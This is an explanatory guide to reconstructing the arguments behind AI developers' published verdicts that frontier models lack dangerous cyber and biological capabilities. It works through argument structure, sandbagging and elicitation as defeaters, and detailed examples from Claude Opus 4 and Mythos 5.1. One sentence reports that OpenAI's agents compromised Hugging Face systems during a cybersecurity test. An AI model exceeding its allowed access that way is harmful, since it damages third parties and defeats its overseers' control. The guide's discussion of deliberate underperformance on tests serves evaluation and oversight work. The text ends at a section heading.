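# How to reconstruct the arguments behind published verdicts that frontier AI models lack dangerous capabilities

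## What an inability determination is

An inability determination is a developer's published verdict that an AI model lacks a specified dangerous capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies publish such verdicts for their most advanced models, often as a sentence or two alongside many pages of test results. An inability argument is the reasoning from the results to the verdict, and developers usually leave much of it unstated.

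Developers test for dangerous capabilities because a model that writes good code and answers scientific questions may also help someone do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mentions common worries that future systems could help malicious people develop biological weapons and could reduce the expertise needed for a sophisticated cyberattack. Other tests concern what a model might do without a malicious user, such as speeding up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Developers cannot safely test whether a model would help somebody release a pathogen, so they use proxy tasks, which are testable tasks that stand in for the harmful activity. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, one proxy was a set of 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong.

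### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which capabilities would be dangerous enough to require action and what it would do in response. Frameworks centre on thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as capability levels that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists at least twelve developers with such a framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Three frameworks matter most for what follows.

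OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rates models in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented new ones.

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The version that took effect in July 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) has thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in positions where they could carry out sabotage, and the automation of research. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that one company's restraint cannot keep the overall risk low.

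Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on "Critical Capability Levels", each defined as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains for significant but less extreme risks.

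A threshold describes a real-world ability that no single test measures. OpenAI's High level in biology, for example, concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats. To connect such a description with test results, a developer picks a cut-off score on each test and treats anything above it as a sign of concern. Confusingly, OpenAI calls its cut-off scores "indicative thresholds". Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which may combine test scores with expert opinion, to warn that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A model can cross an alert threshold and still be well short of the critical level.

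### Where developers publish their verdicts

Most verdicts appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and safety conclusions. The preparedness chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a rating for each of three categories, then describes the tests behind them. Google also publishes separate reports on its framework assessments. One of these, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), covers threat modelling, assessment against the critical and tracked levels, outside testing and the possibility of deliberate underperformance before giving its conclusion on weapons of mass destruction.

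Anthropic also publishes a third kind of document, the risk report, every three to six months. In it, the company argues how much risk its models pose together, including some that only its own staff use. When Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. A reader who wants the reasoning behind one sentence in a system card may therefore also need to read the framework and the latest risk report.

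### Kinds of verdict

OpenAI's handling of Astra between 7 August and 3 September 2026 includes an example of almost every kind of verdict. The simplest is that a model falls below a threshold. On AI self-improvement, OpenAI wrote that "Astra does not reach our High threshold". This is an inability determination in the strict sense because OpenAI is stating that the model lacks the capability.

OpenAI could not make the same claim about cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a post of 7 August 2026, it announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI was reporting that it did not have a sufficient argument that Astra lacked these capabilities, which is different from reporting that Astra had them. Under its framework, the absence of a sufficient argument was enough to make it act.

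An inconclusive verdict leaves open whether a model has the capability. OpenAI came close to one on 18 August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical level. OpenAI used both this wording and the similar "cannot rule out" for Astra within eleven days. They differ in emphasis, since "cannot rule out" means that an attempt to show inability fell short, while "may meet" describes only the state of the evidence. After further tests, OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that the model does meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

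In biology, by contrast, OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", meaning above the threshold. Astra passed the cut-off score on three of four tests, but OpenAI suspected that two of those tests were saturated, meaning that models now score so high on them that the tests can no longer show that a capability is missing. OpenAI added that laboratory studies of uplift (how much a model improves what a person can do, compared with working without it) might change its conclusion. In the summary at the start of the same chapter, OpenAI leaves out that this was a precaution and writes that it "determined" that Astra "reaches" the High level, so someone who reads only the summary could mistake the precaution for a finding.

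A single category can also have two verdicts. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology but decided that it did not need to treat the model as Critical, because Astra did not reach the cut-off on any of the four tests in a newer set. The second verdict is an inability determination and needs its own argument.

### What depends on a verdict

The most immediate consequences are for safeguards and release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

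Astra gives some idea of the burden. After the verdict of 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also delayed parts of the model's development and its release, and voluntarily told the US government about the delay, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The slowdown was also a response to an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents, while running a cybersecurity test, had compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Still, a verdict below the threshold would have spared OpenAI much of this burden, so a developer has an interest in reaching one.

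Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches no critical or tracked level as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. If a model does reach a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind therefore asks for a fuller argument when a model has reached a critical level than when it concludes that the model has not.

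A verdict can also affect how much outside scrutiny a risk report gets. Anthropic commits to a full external review if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the conclusions. That commitment does not apply if Anthropic judges that no model has passed the threshold, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, may still ask for a review.

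Legal duties connect to verdicts less directly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But the companies cover legal compliance in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that applies parts of its voluntary approach to Californian and European obligations, and Anthropic handles SB 53 outside its scaling policy. A verdict under a company's own framework is therefore not a legal finding, though the same tests may inform both.

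### Inability and the other safety arguments

An inability argument is one of several ways to argue that an AI system is safe. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four families and arrange them by the power of the AI they suit:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it could not cause one given the measures that people have placed around it.
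- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause great harm but will behave well.
- **Deference:** AI advisers whose judgement is credible assert that the system is safe.

An inability argument should hold even with every safeguard switched off, whereas an argument from safeguards relies on them to prevent harm the model might otherwise do. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment on either basis. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

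Developers make inability arguments more often than they spell them out. According to *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making one. The institute considers the argument a good one for systems of low capability, but holds that confidence should fall as results approach a threshold. It then matters much more whether the tests capture the dangerous ability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). At that point a developer needs arguments about safeguards. These usually still include some claim of inability, because safeguards against human misuse do not deal with a model that can cause harm on its own initiative.

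### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

The terms used to analyse such arguments are older than AI. Suppose a council must decide whether to strengthen an old stone bridge, and its surveyor advises against the expense. Her claim is that the bridge does not need to carry lorries. She supports it with a narrower statement, called a subclaim, that no lorries use the lane leading to the bridge. Her evidence is that a camera recorded none in a week.

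Between the camera's record and the subclaim lies a warrant, the reason why the one supports the other. Here it is that the week was a typical one. There is another between the subclaim and the claim, namely that a lane without lorries today will stay without them. People rarely write warrants down, because they seem too obvious to mention. A defeater is a specific doubt which, if it holds, breaks a step of the argument. Perhaps the quarry at the end of the lane had closed for its summer holiday during the week of the count. (Had the surveyor argued instead that new steel beams would bear the weight of a lorry, hers would have been an argument from safeguards.)

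Goemans and colleagues set out the same parts in a formal notation for AI, in which "side-claims" serve as warrants. One of OpenAI's biology tests for Astra shows how a verdict can depend on a warrant. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed for laboratory work, and its cut-off is 80%, a baseline drawn from experts' most common answers. Astra scored 63%. Inferring from this score that Astra lacks the knowledge requires the warrant that a model which fails to give the right answer does not know it. OpenAI recognised refusals as a defeater, because it trains its models to refuse some hazardous questions and Astra had refused many on this test. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. That figure is an upper bound, and Astra's real ability may lie anywhere between the two scores, so the test cannot support a verdict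 of inability.

An argument with a broken step can still have a true conclusion. Suppose the quarry was closed during the surveyor's count, but has sent its stone out by rail for years. She is right that no lorries will come, but her evidence doesn't establish it. A well-supported claim can also turn out to be false. Even if she had counted carefully for a whole year, the quarry's next owner might buy a fleet of lorries. Finding out whether a verdict is true therefore takes a different kind of inquiry from checking whether the published argument establishes it. Someone who finds a gap in an inability argument has not shown that the model is dangerous. But many of the tests use unpublished data, so outsiders cannot run them and depend heavily on the argument when deciding how far to trust the verdict.

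Developers sometimes draw this distinction about their own work. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced its determination that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross" the threshold its policy then set for automated AI research. In the same notice, it admitted that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic stood by the verdict but, rather than rely on those assessments alone, also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Its policy would have required it to address a closely related subject if it had determined that the model crossed the threshold.

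## Writing a verdict out as an argument

Readers can write out the argument behind a verdict in six steps. The order matters because anyone who starts with the results will be tempted to reinterpret the verdict to fit them.

1. Find the sentence in which the developer gives its verdict and copy it word for word. "Does not have", "does not demonstrate" and "cannot rule out" are different claims. If the developer words the verdict differently in two places, copy both.
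2. Copy the threshold from the version of the safety framework in force at the time. Developers revise their frameworks, so the current version may set a different standard.
3. List the evidence that the developer says it relied on. Some of the tests in a card may have had no bearing on the verdict. In its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, Anthropic reported results on a public set of hacking exercises but did not consider them "load-bearing".
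4. Write the subclaims that would connect the evidence with the threshold. Start from the verdict and ask what would have to be true for it to follow. Ask the same about each answer, and stop at statements that a test result can support directly.
5. Mark every line as stated, implied or supplied. A stated line appears in the developer's own account of the verdict. An implied line does not, but the developer's words make little sense without it. A supplied line comes from the person doing the reconstruction, who adds it because the argument has a hole there.
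6. Record each doubt as a defeater, next to the line it would break.

A defeater such as "the tests may be unrealistic" is too vague for anyone to answer. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each doubt, organised by the questions what, who, when, where, why and how. They write about physical systems such as drones, but their sixteen criteria, drawn from a review of 46 papers, suit AI equally well. A card should record how someone found the doubt, their expertise, the part of the system affected, the doubt's seriousness, any action taken and the remaining risk. Gohar and colleagues also want reviewers to keep the challenges they reject, because an auditor can learn as much from these as from the ones they accept.

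### Charitable and strict readings

Someone who finds a missing step in an argument can either supply the best one available or leave the gap open. Supplying it is charitable, and it helps in judging whether the verdict is true because it tests the strongest case for it. But it may also credit the developer with reasoning that perhaps nobody at the company ever did, since someone who knows the field well enough can fill the gaps in the argument for almost any verdict.

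A strict reading counts only what the developer wrote. It works for judging whether the published argument establishes the verdict, but it doesn't distinguish a step that seemed too obvious to mention from one that nobody considered. It also misses unpublished reasoning. Before Claude Opus 4 was released, one team at Anthropic wrote a report on the model's capabilities and another independently criticised the report, according to the company's *System Card* (2025). Anthropic arranged to give the American and British government institutes a copy with minimal redactions. That report may include steps that are missing from the public card.

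The marks from step five let one reconstruction serve for both the charitable reading, which includes the supplied lines, and the strict reading, which omits them.

### A template for cyber inability arguments

The template by Goemans and colleagues shows what a finished argument can look like. It concerns a hypothetical system and uses a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE. Claims and evidence have their usual meaning, but an "argument" in CAE is only the step from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule that bridges what we know and the claim under investigation.

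Goemans and colleagues use two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts and needs a warrant that the parts together cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar, such as a test in place of a real attack, and needs a warrant that the two are similar enough. The template descends through eight levels, numbered from 0.

**Levels 0 and 1 cover the objective.** The top claim is that the whole system is acceptably safe. Goemans and colleagues divide this claim by type of risk and follow only the cyber branch.

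Level 2 of the template separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Developers can test for conventional attacks because they know what these look like. They can't write tests for attacks nobody has thought of, so the template relies instead on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. This part of an "inability" argument therefore depends on how well the developer would respond. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters here: harm may come faster than the monitors can react, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

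Level 3 covers risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers need to check at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. One defeater is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret.

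At levels 4 and 5, the proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Cut-off scores correspond to the skill of different attackers. The claim is that the system cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience. This claim needs two warrants, that the challenges predict success in real attacks and that the cut-offs separate one level of skill from the next. Experiments with people of known skill would best support the cut-offs. A defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the system does badly.

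**Level 6 covers evaluation settings.** Developers can have the system attempt the tasks alone, give it a human overseer, or measure how much it helps people. These settings can produce different results, because a skilled attacker who builds an autonomous agent may get more out of a model than someone who only chats with it.

**Level 7 (results)** is the lowest level and contains a specific claim, such as that the system scored below the cut-off in a given setting. The score could be too low because the evaluators did not try hard enough to elicit the system's best performance, or because the system deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Goemans and colleagues suggest training the system on examples of the task to check for both. They concede that a nation state may have better examples than the evaluators, and propose cautious cut-offs to allow for this.

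Goemans and colleagues assume some completeness claims without arguing for them, such as that every attack is either conventional or novel, and that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. The claim about attacks is true by definition, but the one about scores is empirical and could be wrong. The AI Security Institute, which worked on the template, reports that making the argument explicit revealed many specific disagreements.

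The traditional alternative to CAE in philosophy is a list of numbered premises followed by a conclusion. When the list is short, readers can easily check whether the conclusion follows. When it is long, they lose track of which evidence supports which premise, and a CAE diagram shows those links more clearly. But a CAE diagram can look orderly even when one of its steps is invalid. It therefore makes sense to use numbered premises for the central inference and CAE for the rest of the argument.

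### The logical core

The central inference of most verdicts based on tests has two premises:

1. If the model could do harm H, it would score at least c on proxy task P when well elicited.
2. The model was well elicited and scored below c on P.
3. Therefore, the model cannot do H.

This form, called *modus tollens*, is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. In practice the first premise usually has exceptions, which make the conclusion only probable.

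A similar but invalid argument begins with "if the model scores at least c, it can do H" and concludes from a low score that the model cannot. Anyone who has won a round-the-world yacht race can cross an ocean, but so can many people who lost. To support a verdict of inability, a test has to measure something that H requires, as crossing an ocean alone requires being able to steer a boat. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between "rule-out" evaluations, meant to establish that a model falls below a threshold, and "rule-in" evaluations, meant to show that it has crossed one. Rule-in evaluations are harder, and a model may fail them and still be dangerous.

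The core also shows which premises every rule-out needs. The conclusion is about H, but the verdict is about a threshold, so H must be what the threshold describes, and the argument must cover every important way of causing it. The first premise requires a proxy that no dangerous model would fail. "Well elicited" combines a claim about the testers' effort with one about the model's behaviour. "The model" has to mean the one that people will use, and "cannot" has to remain true after the day of the test. That makes seven premises:

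1. **Threshold:** the developer has read its own threshold correctly.
2. **Risk models:** they cover every important route to the harm.
3. **Proxy:** any model that could do the harm would reach the cut-off score.
4. **Elicitation:** the testers got about as much out of the model as its likely users could.
5. **No sandbagging:** the model did not deliberately underperform.
6. **Same system:** the tested model is the deployed one, or at least as capable.
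7. **Time:** the conclusion holds for as long as the developer relies on it.

When every component of an argument must hold, small doubts about each one add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated that a fragment of the Goemans template with seven independent components would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

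### An example: Claude Opus 4 and cyberattacks

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. After testing their hacking ability, Anthropic wrote that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". "Do not demonstrate" is weaker than "do not have", but Anthropic uses it to reach a conclusion about risk, so someone reconstructing the argument can treat it as a verdict that the models lack these capabilities.

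Anthropic's policy at the time had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also recorded. Instead, Anthropic described two levels of concern in the card. At the lower level, a model could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite attackers work on a larger scale. At the higher level, it could substantially help sophisticated state-level attackers. Anthropic didn't define "catastrophically risky" or link the phrase to either level. It counted ransomware among "sub-catastrophic" risks, although its description of the lower level includes a large increase in small attacks. The verdict is most naturally read as denying that the model could cause a catastrophe at either level.

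**The evidence.** Anthropic named two groups of tests as its "key indicators for catastrophic risk". In the first, Opus 4 solved two of four capture-the-flag challenges on networks of several machines. In the second, it attacked three simulated networks, or "ranges", of 25 to 50 computers using a harness, software that carried out low-level steps for it. Anthropic gave no scores for the ranges and reported only that Opus 4's performance was "generally higher" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on all three. It did not test Sonnet 4 on the ranges, although the verdict covers both models.

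The remaining challenges were in areas such as web applications, cryptography and "pwn" (breaking into insecure software on a remote server). Opus 4 solved 31 of 58 challenges across the five categories with scores in the card. *From Scripts to Strategy*, by Irregular, the company that tested the models with Anthropic, reports 31 of 48. Neither account explains the difference.

Anthropic explained that failure on the pwn challenges would matter because consistent success on them is "likely a minimum requirement" for a model to assist meaningfully in cyber operations. This is almost exactly the proxy premise that the logical core requires. Opus 4 solved five of the seven easy and medium challenges and neither of the two hard ones. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, so Opus 4 cannot have solved more than five consistently.

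Anthropic did not give a cut-off for "consistent success". Three months earlier, its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had described the requirement as consistent success, "particularly near 100% solve rate on Easy and Medium difficulties". Opus 4 fell short of that standard, which supports the verdict. But Anthropic had since changed the set of challenges and added the word "likely", so it may no longer have been using that figure.

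The warrant also conflicts with another passage in the same card. Anthropic wrote of web applications that models "could provide meaningful uplift even with moderate success rates", and Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 web challenges. If web skills alone can provide meaningful uplift, consistent success on pwn is not a minimum requirement for uplift. The two statements are compatible only if "cyber operations" means something more ambitious than attacks on websites.

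The argument about the ranges is missing a warrant, so the reconstructor has to supply a reason why high scores would not be alarming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already achieved every objective on two of the three ranges, succeeding at least once in five attempts on each. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an outside review, inferred that Opus 4's performance must have been high and called Anthropic's reasoning "very unclear". In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said it did not regard the results as a sign of immediate harm because the harness did not yet generalise beyond these ranges, but it did not repeat this reason for Opus 4.

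The finished reconstruction, for Opus 4 only, looks like this:

- **Claim (stated):** Opus 4 does not demonstrate catastrophically risky cyber capabilities.
  - **Warrant (implied):** the subclaims below cover every important route to a cyber catastrophe.
    - **Defeater 1:** without a formal threshold, it is unclear which harms count as catastrophic.
  - **Subclaim A (implied):** Opus 4 cannot meaningfully assist in cyber operations.
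    - **Warrant (stated):** consistent success on pwn challenges is likely a minimum requirement for such help.
      - **Defeater 2:** moderate success on web applications may already provide meaningful uplift.
    - **Subclaim A1 (implied):** Opus 4 does not succeed consistently on pwn challenges.
      - **Evidence (stated):** it solved five of nine, with 30 attempts at each.
      - **Warrant (supplied from the earlier card):** consistent success means solving nearly all the easy and medium ones.
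  - **Subclaim B (supplied):** its results on the key indicators do not point to catastrophic ability.
    - **Evidence (stated):** it solved two of four network challenges and did "generally higher" than its predecessor on the ranges.
    - **Warrant (supplied from the earlier card):** the harness does not work outside the ranges.
      - **Defeater 3:** Anthropic published neither the range scores nor a cut-off, and the scores were probably high.
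  - **Subclaim C (implied):** the scores reflect the model's real ability.
    - **Evidence (stated):** the model had standard hacking tools, and its refusals did not lower the scores.
    - **Evidence (stated):** reviewers saw no sign of sandbagging in a sample of transcripts.
  - **Subclaim D (stated):** the results come from the deployed model, unless Anthropic notes otherwise.
  - **Subclaim E (supplied):** the verdict will hold for as long as people use the model.

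Defeater 3 affects the tests that Anthropic itself considered most informative about catastrophe, so it deserves a card of its own:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Opus 4 may have scored high enough on the ranges to indicate dangerous ability. |
| Who | AI Lab Watch, an outside reviewer using published documents. |
| When | After release, from a comparison with the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. |
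| Where | The step from the range results to subclaim B. |
| Why | The earlier model had achieved every objective on two of the three ranges, and Opus 4 did better. |
| How | Anthropic could publish the scores, a cut-off and evidence on whether the harness works elsewhere. Until then, the doubt remains open. |

Read strictly, the published argument does not establish the verdict, because without the supplied lines subclaim A1 has no cut-off and nothing connects the range results with safety. A charitable reading that includes those lines makes the case respectable but leaves Defeater 2 unanswered.

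A charitable reader could also draw on what the testers published afterwards. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) reported trouble keeping to a long plan when something unexpected happened. This would be a good reason to doubt that the model could run a large attack by itself, but it is less reassuring about attacks planned by a skilled person. Irregular described similar weaknesses, but most of the failures it described in detail were by Sonnet 4, the weaker model.

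The supplied warrant about the harness soon became weaker for newer models. Anthropic later found that, without the special harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed one range in two of five trials but still made no meaningful progress on five of the nine ranges. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability Critical.

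## Comparing the threshold's words with the evidence cited

An argument for a verdict can go wrong before any testing starts if the developer reads its own threshold too narrowly. Readers can check for this by comparing each phrase of the threshold with the evidence cited.

A reader can start by splitting the threshold into elements, which are phrases that a model could satisfy or fail separately. The reader then lists each piece of evidence next to the element it bears on, notes whether it supports or weakens the verdict, and finally marks every element that has no evidence.

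Suppose a beach employs only lifeguards who can bring an unconscious adult ashore through heavy surf. One applicant submits a fast time for 400 metres in a heated pool and full marks in a first-aid quiz. The pool time is evidence that she can swim, and the quiz is useful evidence of what she knows about unconscious people, but neither tested her ability to tow one or to swim in surf.

Thresholds usually join their elements with "and", so a model that lacks just one of them falls below the threshold. In the same way, a lifeguard applicant who can't tow an adult is unsuitable, however well she swims. A developer arguing for inability therefore only needs to show that the model clearly fails on one element. Missing evidence about an element doesn't show this. If nobody has seen the applicant swim in surf, there is reason to test her but no basis for concluding that she would struggle.

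### Common gaps

The evidence often measures knowledge when the threshold describes actions. Developers like question-and-answer benchmarks because they are cheap to run and easy to compare. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that they made up around 40% of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has written that assessing AI's contribution to biological risk takes more than a quiz, and that tests need to involve real people. A low score may still be enough to show that a model falls below the threshold, but if the score is high, the developer needs other evidence to argue this.

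Another mismatch occurs when the threshold covers a whole process but the tests cover only one stage. If the model fails at a stage that nobody can skip, the result still supports a verdict of inability, but if it succeeds, the verdict needs evidence about another stage.

A developer can also substitute a cut-off score for the threshold, so that "below the cut-off" becomes "below the threshold" by the end of the chapter. Readers can catch this by looking for the developer's explanation of why the two should coincide, which is often missing.

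The threshold may change between models. Two verdicts of "below the threshold" then mean different things, but a reader who sees only the verdicts will think the threshold stayed the same.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

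Anthropic has tended to treat the lower threshold as crossed without claiming to know that it was. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger safeguards although it was unsure whether the model had reached the predecessor of CB-1. It did much the same for Claude Mythos 5.1. In the summary of that model's system card, published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the body, it writes that this is hard to say with full confidence, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as having these capabilities.

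When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 against the CB-1 threshold, it did not treat passing most of its cut-off scores as proof that the model had crossed the threshold. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the cut-off of 0.80, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions that included images, where experts averaged 0.221. On another test it met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, far short of even the "low concern" level, but Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the results are very informative about the real world. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1.

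CB-2 is where Anthropic makes inability determinations. It placed Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as having CB-1 capabilities only, and then on Mythos 5.1. The last of these verdicts has a detailed published case behind it. (Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards.)

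### Splitting CB-2 into elements

Under the policy in force at the time, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind. Anthropic spells out what this means in the next sentence and in a series of footnotes. Together they give six elements:

- **Substitution:** the model stands in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. "Small" could mean hundreds.
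- **Scope:** with the model's help, a team could accomplish the whole process, from design to deployment.
- **Team:** it is well resourced, for example with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes.
- **Baseline:** without the model, the team would have to recruit such a specialist, even if it had the best AI of 2023.
- **Novelty:** the weapon is new.
- **Harm:** its consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

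A reader who skips the footnotes might imagine a team of amateurs and so overestimate how much the model needs to contribute. They might also miss the baseline and ask whether Mythos 5.1 is better than the model before it, when the policy concerns everything AI has added since 2023.

### Placing the evidence on Mythos 5.1

The most direct evidence on substitution comes from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model. Anthropic asked experts in fields such as virology and chemical defence to work out catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare and crucial insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also assessed Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 as equal or worse. No expert has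 yet given any model a 4.

This supports the verdict, since the top of the scale closely matches the threshold's wording. But there are few ratings, and the chemistry ones conflict. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model 3, which the scale describes as comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third rated it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the three worked on different problems, or one was worse at getting help from the model. The 0 adds little support for the verdict, because a verdict of inability has to hold for the people who get the most out of a model, and two of the three experts rated it one step below the top.

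The experts also rated their scenarios largely feasible, on a scale from 0 to 3. This is evidence about scope, and it counts against the verdict. Anthropic then had its own STEM Fellows try a similar exercise. The fellows' plans were only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in laboratory protocols and practical organisation, and they reported that they had to draw on their own expertise to ask useful questions. The contrast suggests that the experts had supplied something the model lacked, which again supports the verdict, although Anthropic doesn't say how the fellows' backgrounds compared with those of the team in the policy.

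A tabletop exercise produced the most awkward result for Anthropic. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, formed five teams and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team had a PhD biologist and someone skilled in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. If the generalists matched the specialists, the model might have made up for their missing expertise.

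The generalist teams very nearly matched the specialist teams, which scored slightly higher overall. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario" and that specialists keep a modest edge because they notice technical details that the model misses.

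A defender of the verdict can fairly answer that the specialists in the exercise were not necessarily world leaders, and that writing a plan in two working days is far easier than carrying one out. The exercise also had no group working without the model, so nobody can tell how much the model contributed to the generalists' success. Still, Anthropic said the exercise was meant to find out whether teams of generalists using the model could match world-leading specialists. If the generalists' failure would have counted in favour of the verdict, their success has to count against it.

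The last major piece of evidence concerns the design of biological sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given 57 people a task that combines machine learning with biology. They had to use a small set of measurements to predict how well other sequences would perform and to design better ones. The participants came from what Anthropic calls "the leading edge" of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5.1 attempted the task eight times. Its average score beat three-quarters of the participants on design and nine-tenths on prediction, and one of its prediction attempts beat everyone. Anthropic concluded that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" on this kind of work.

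This too counts against the verdict, but less than it may seem to, because design is one stage of a long process and the people had no more than three hours. Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient", so a high score means only that Anthropic can't base its verdict on this stage. The same is true of a second test by Dyno, in which the model had to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble properly. Mythos 5.1 also passed the cut-off on that test, though there are no human scores to compare it with.

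The comparison now looks like this:

| Element | Supports the verdict | Cuts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | No expert gave the top rating | Generalists nearly matched specialists; strong results in design |
| Scope | Fellows' plans were only marginally feasible | Experts' scenarios were largely feasible |
| Team | No evidence | No evidence |
| Baseline | No evidence | Most tabletop participants thought the task impossible without the model |
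| Novelty | Reviewers saw few new ideas from the model | A generalist team using it scored highest for innovation |
| Harm | No separate evidence | No separate evidence |

The empty cells for harm matter little, since Anthropic doesn't argue that the model falls short because the weapons would be too weak. The row for the team matters more, because none of the exercises gave people anything like millions of dollars or months of work. A well-funded team might find ways around weaknesses that stop someone working for an afternoon. For the baseline, Anthropic mostly compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Finding it little better than Mythos 5 is reassuring only if the verdict on Mythos 5 was right, and Anthropic had called that verdict much less clear.

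### How Anthropic reconciles the results

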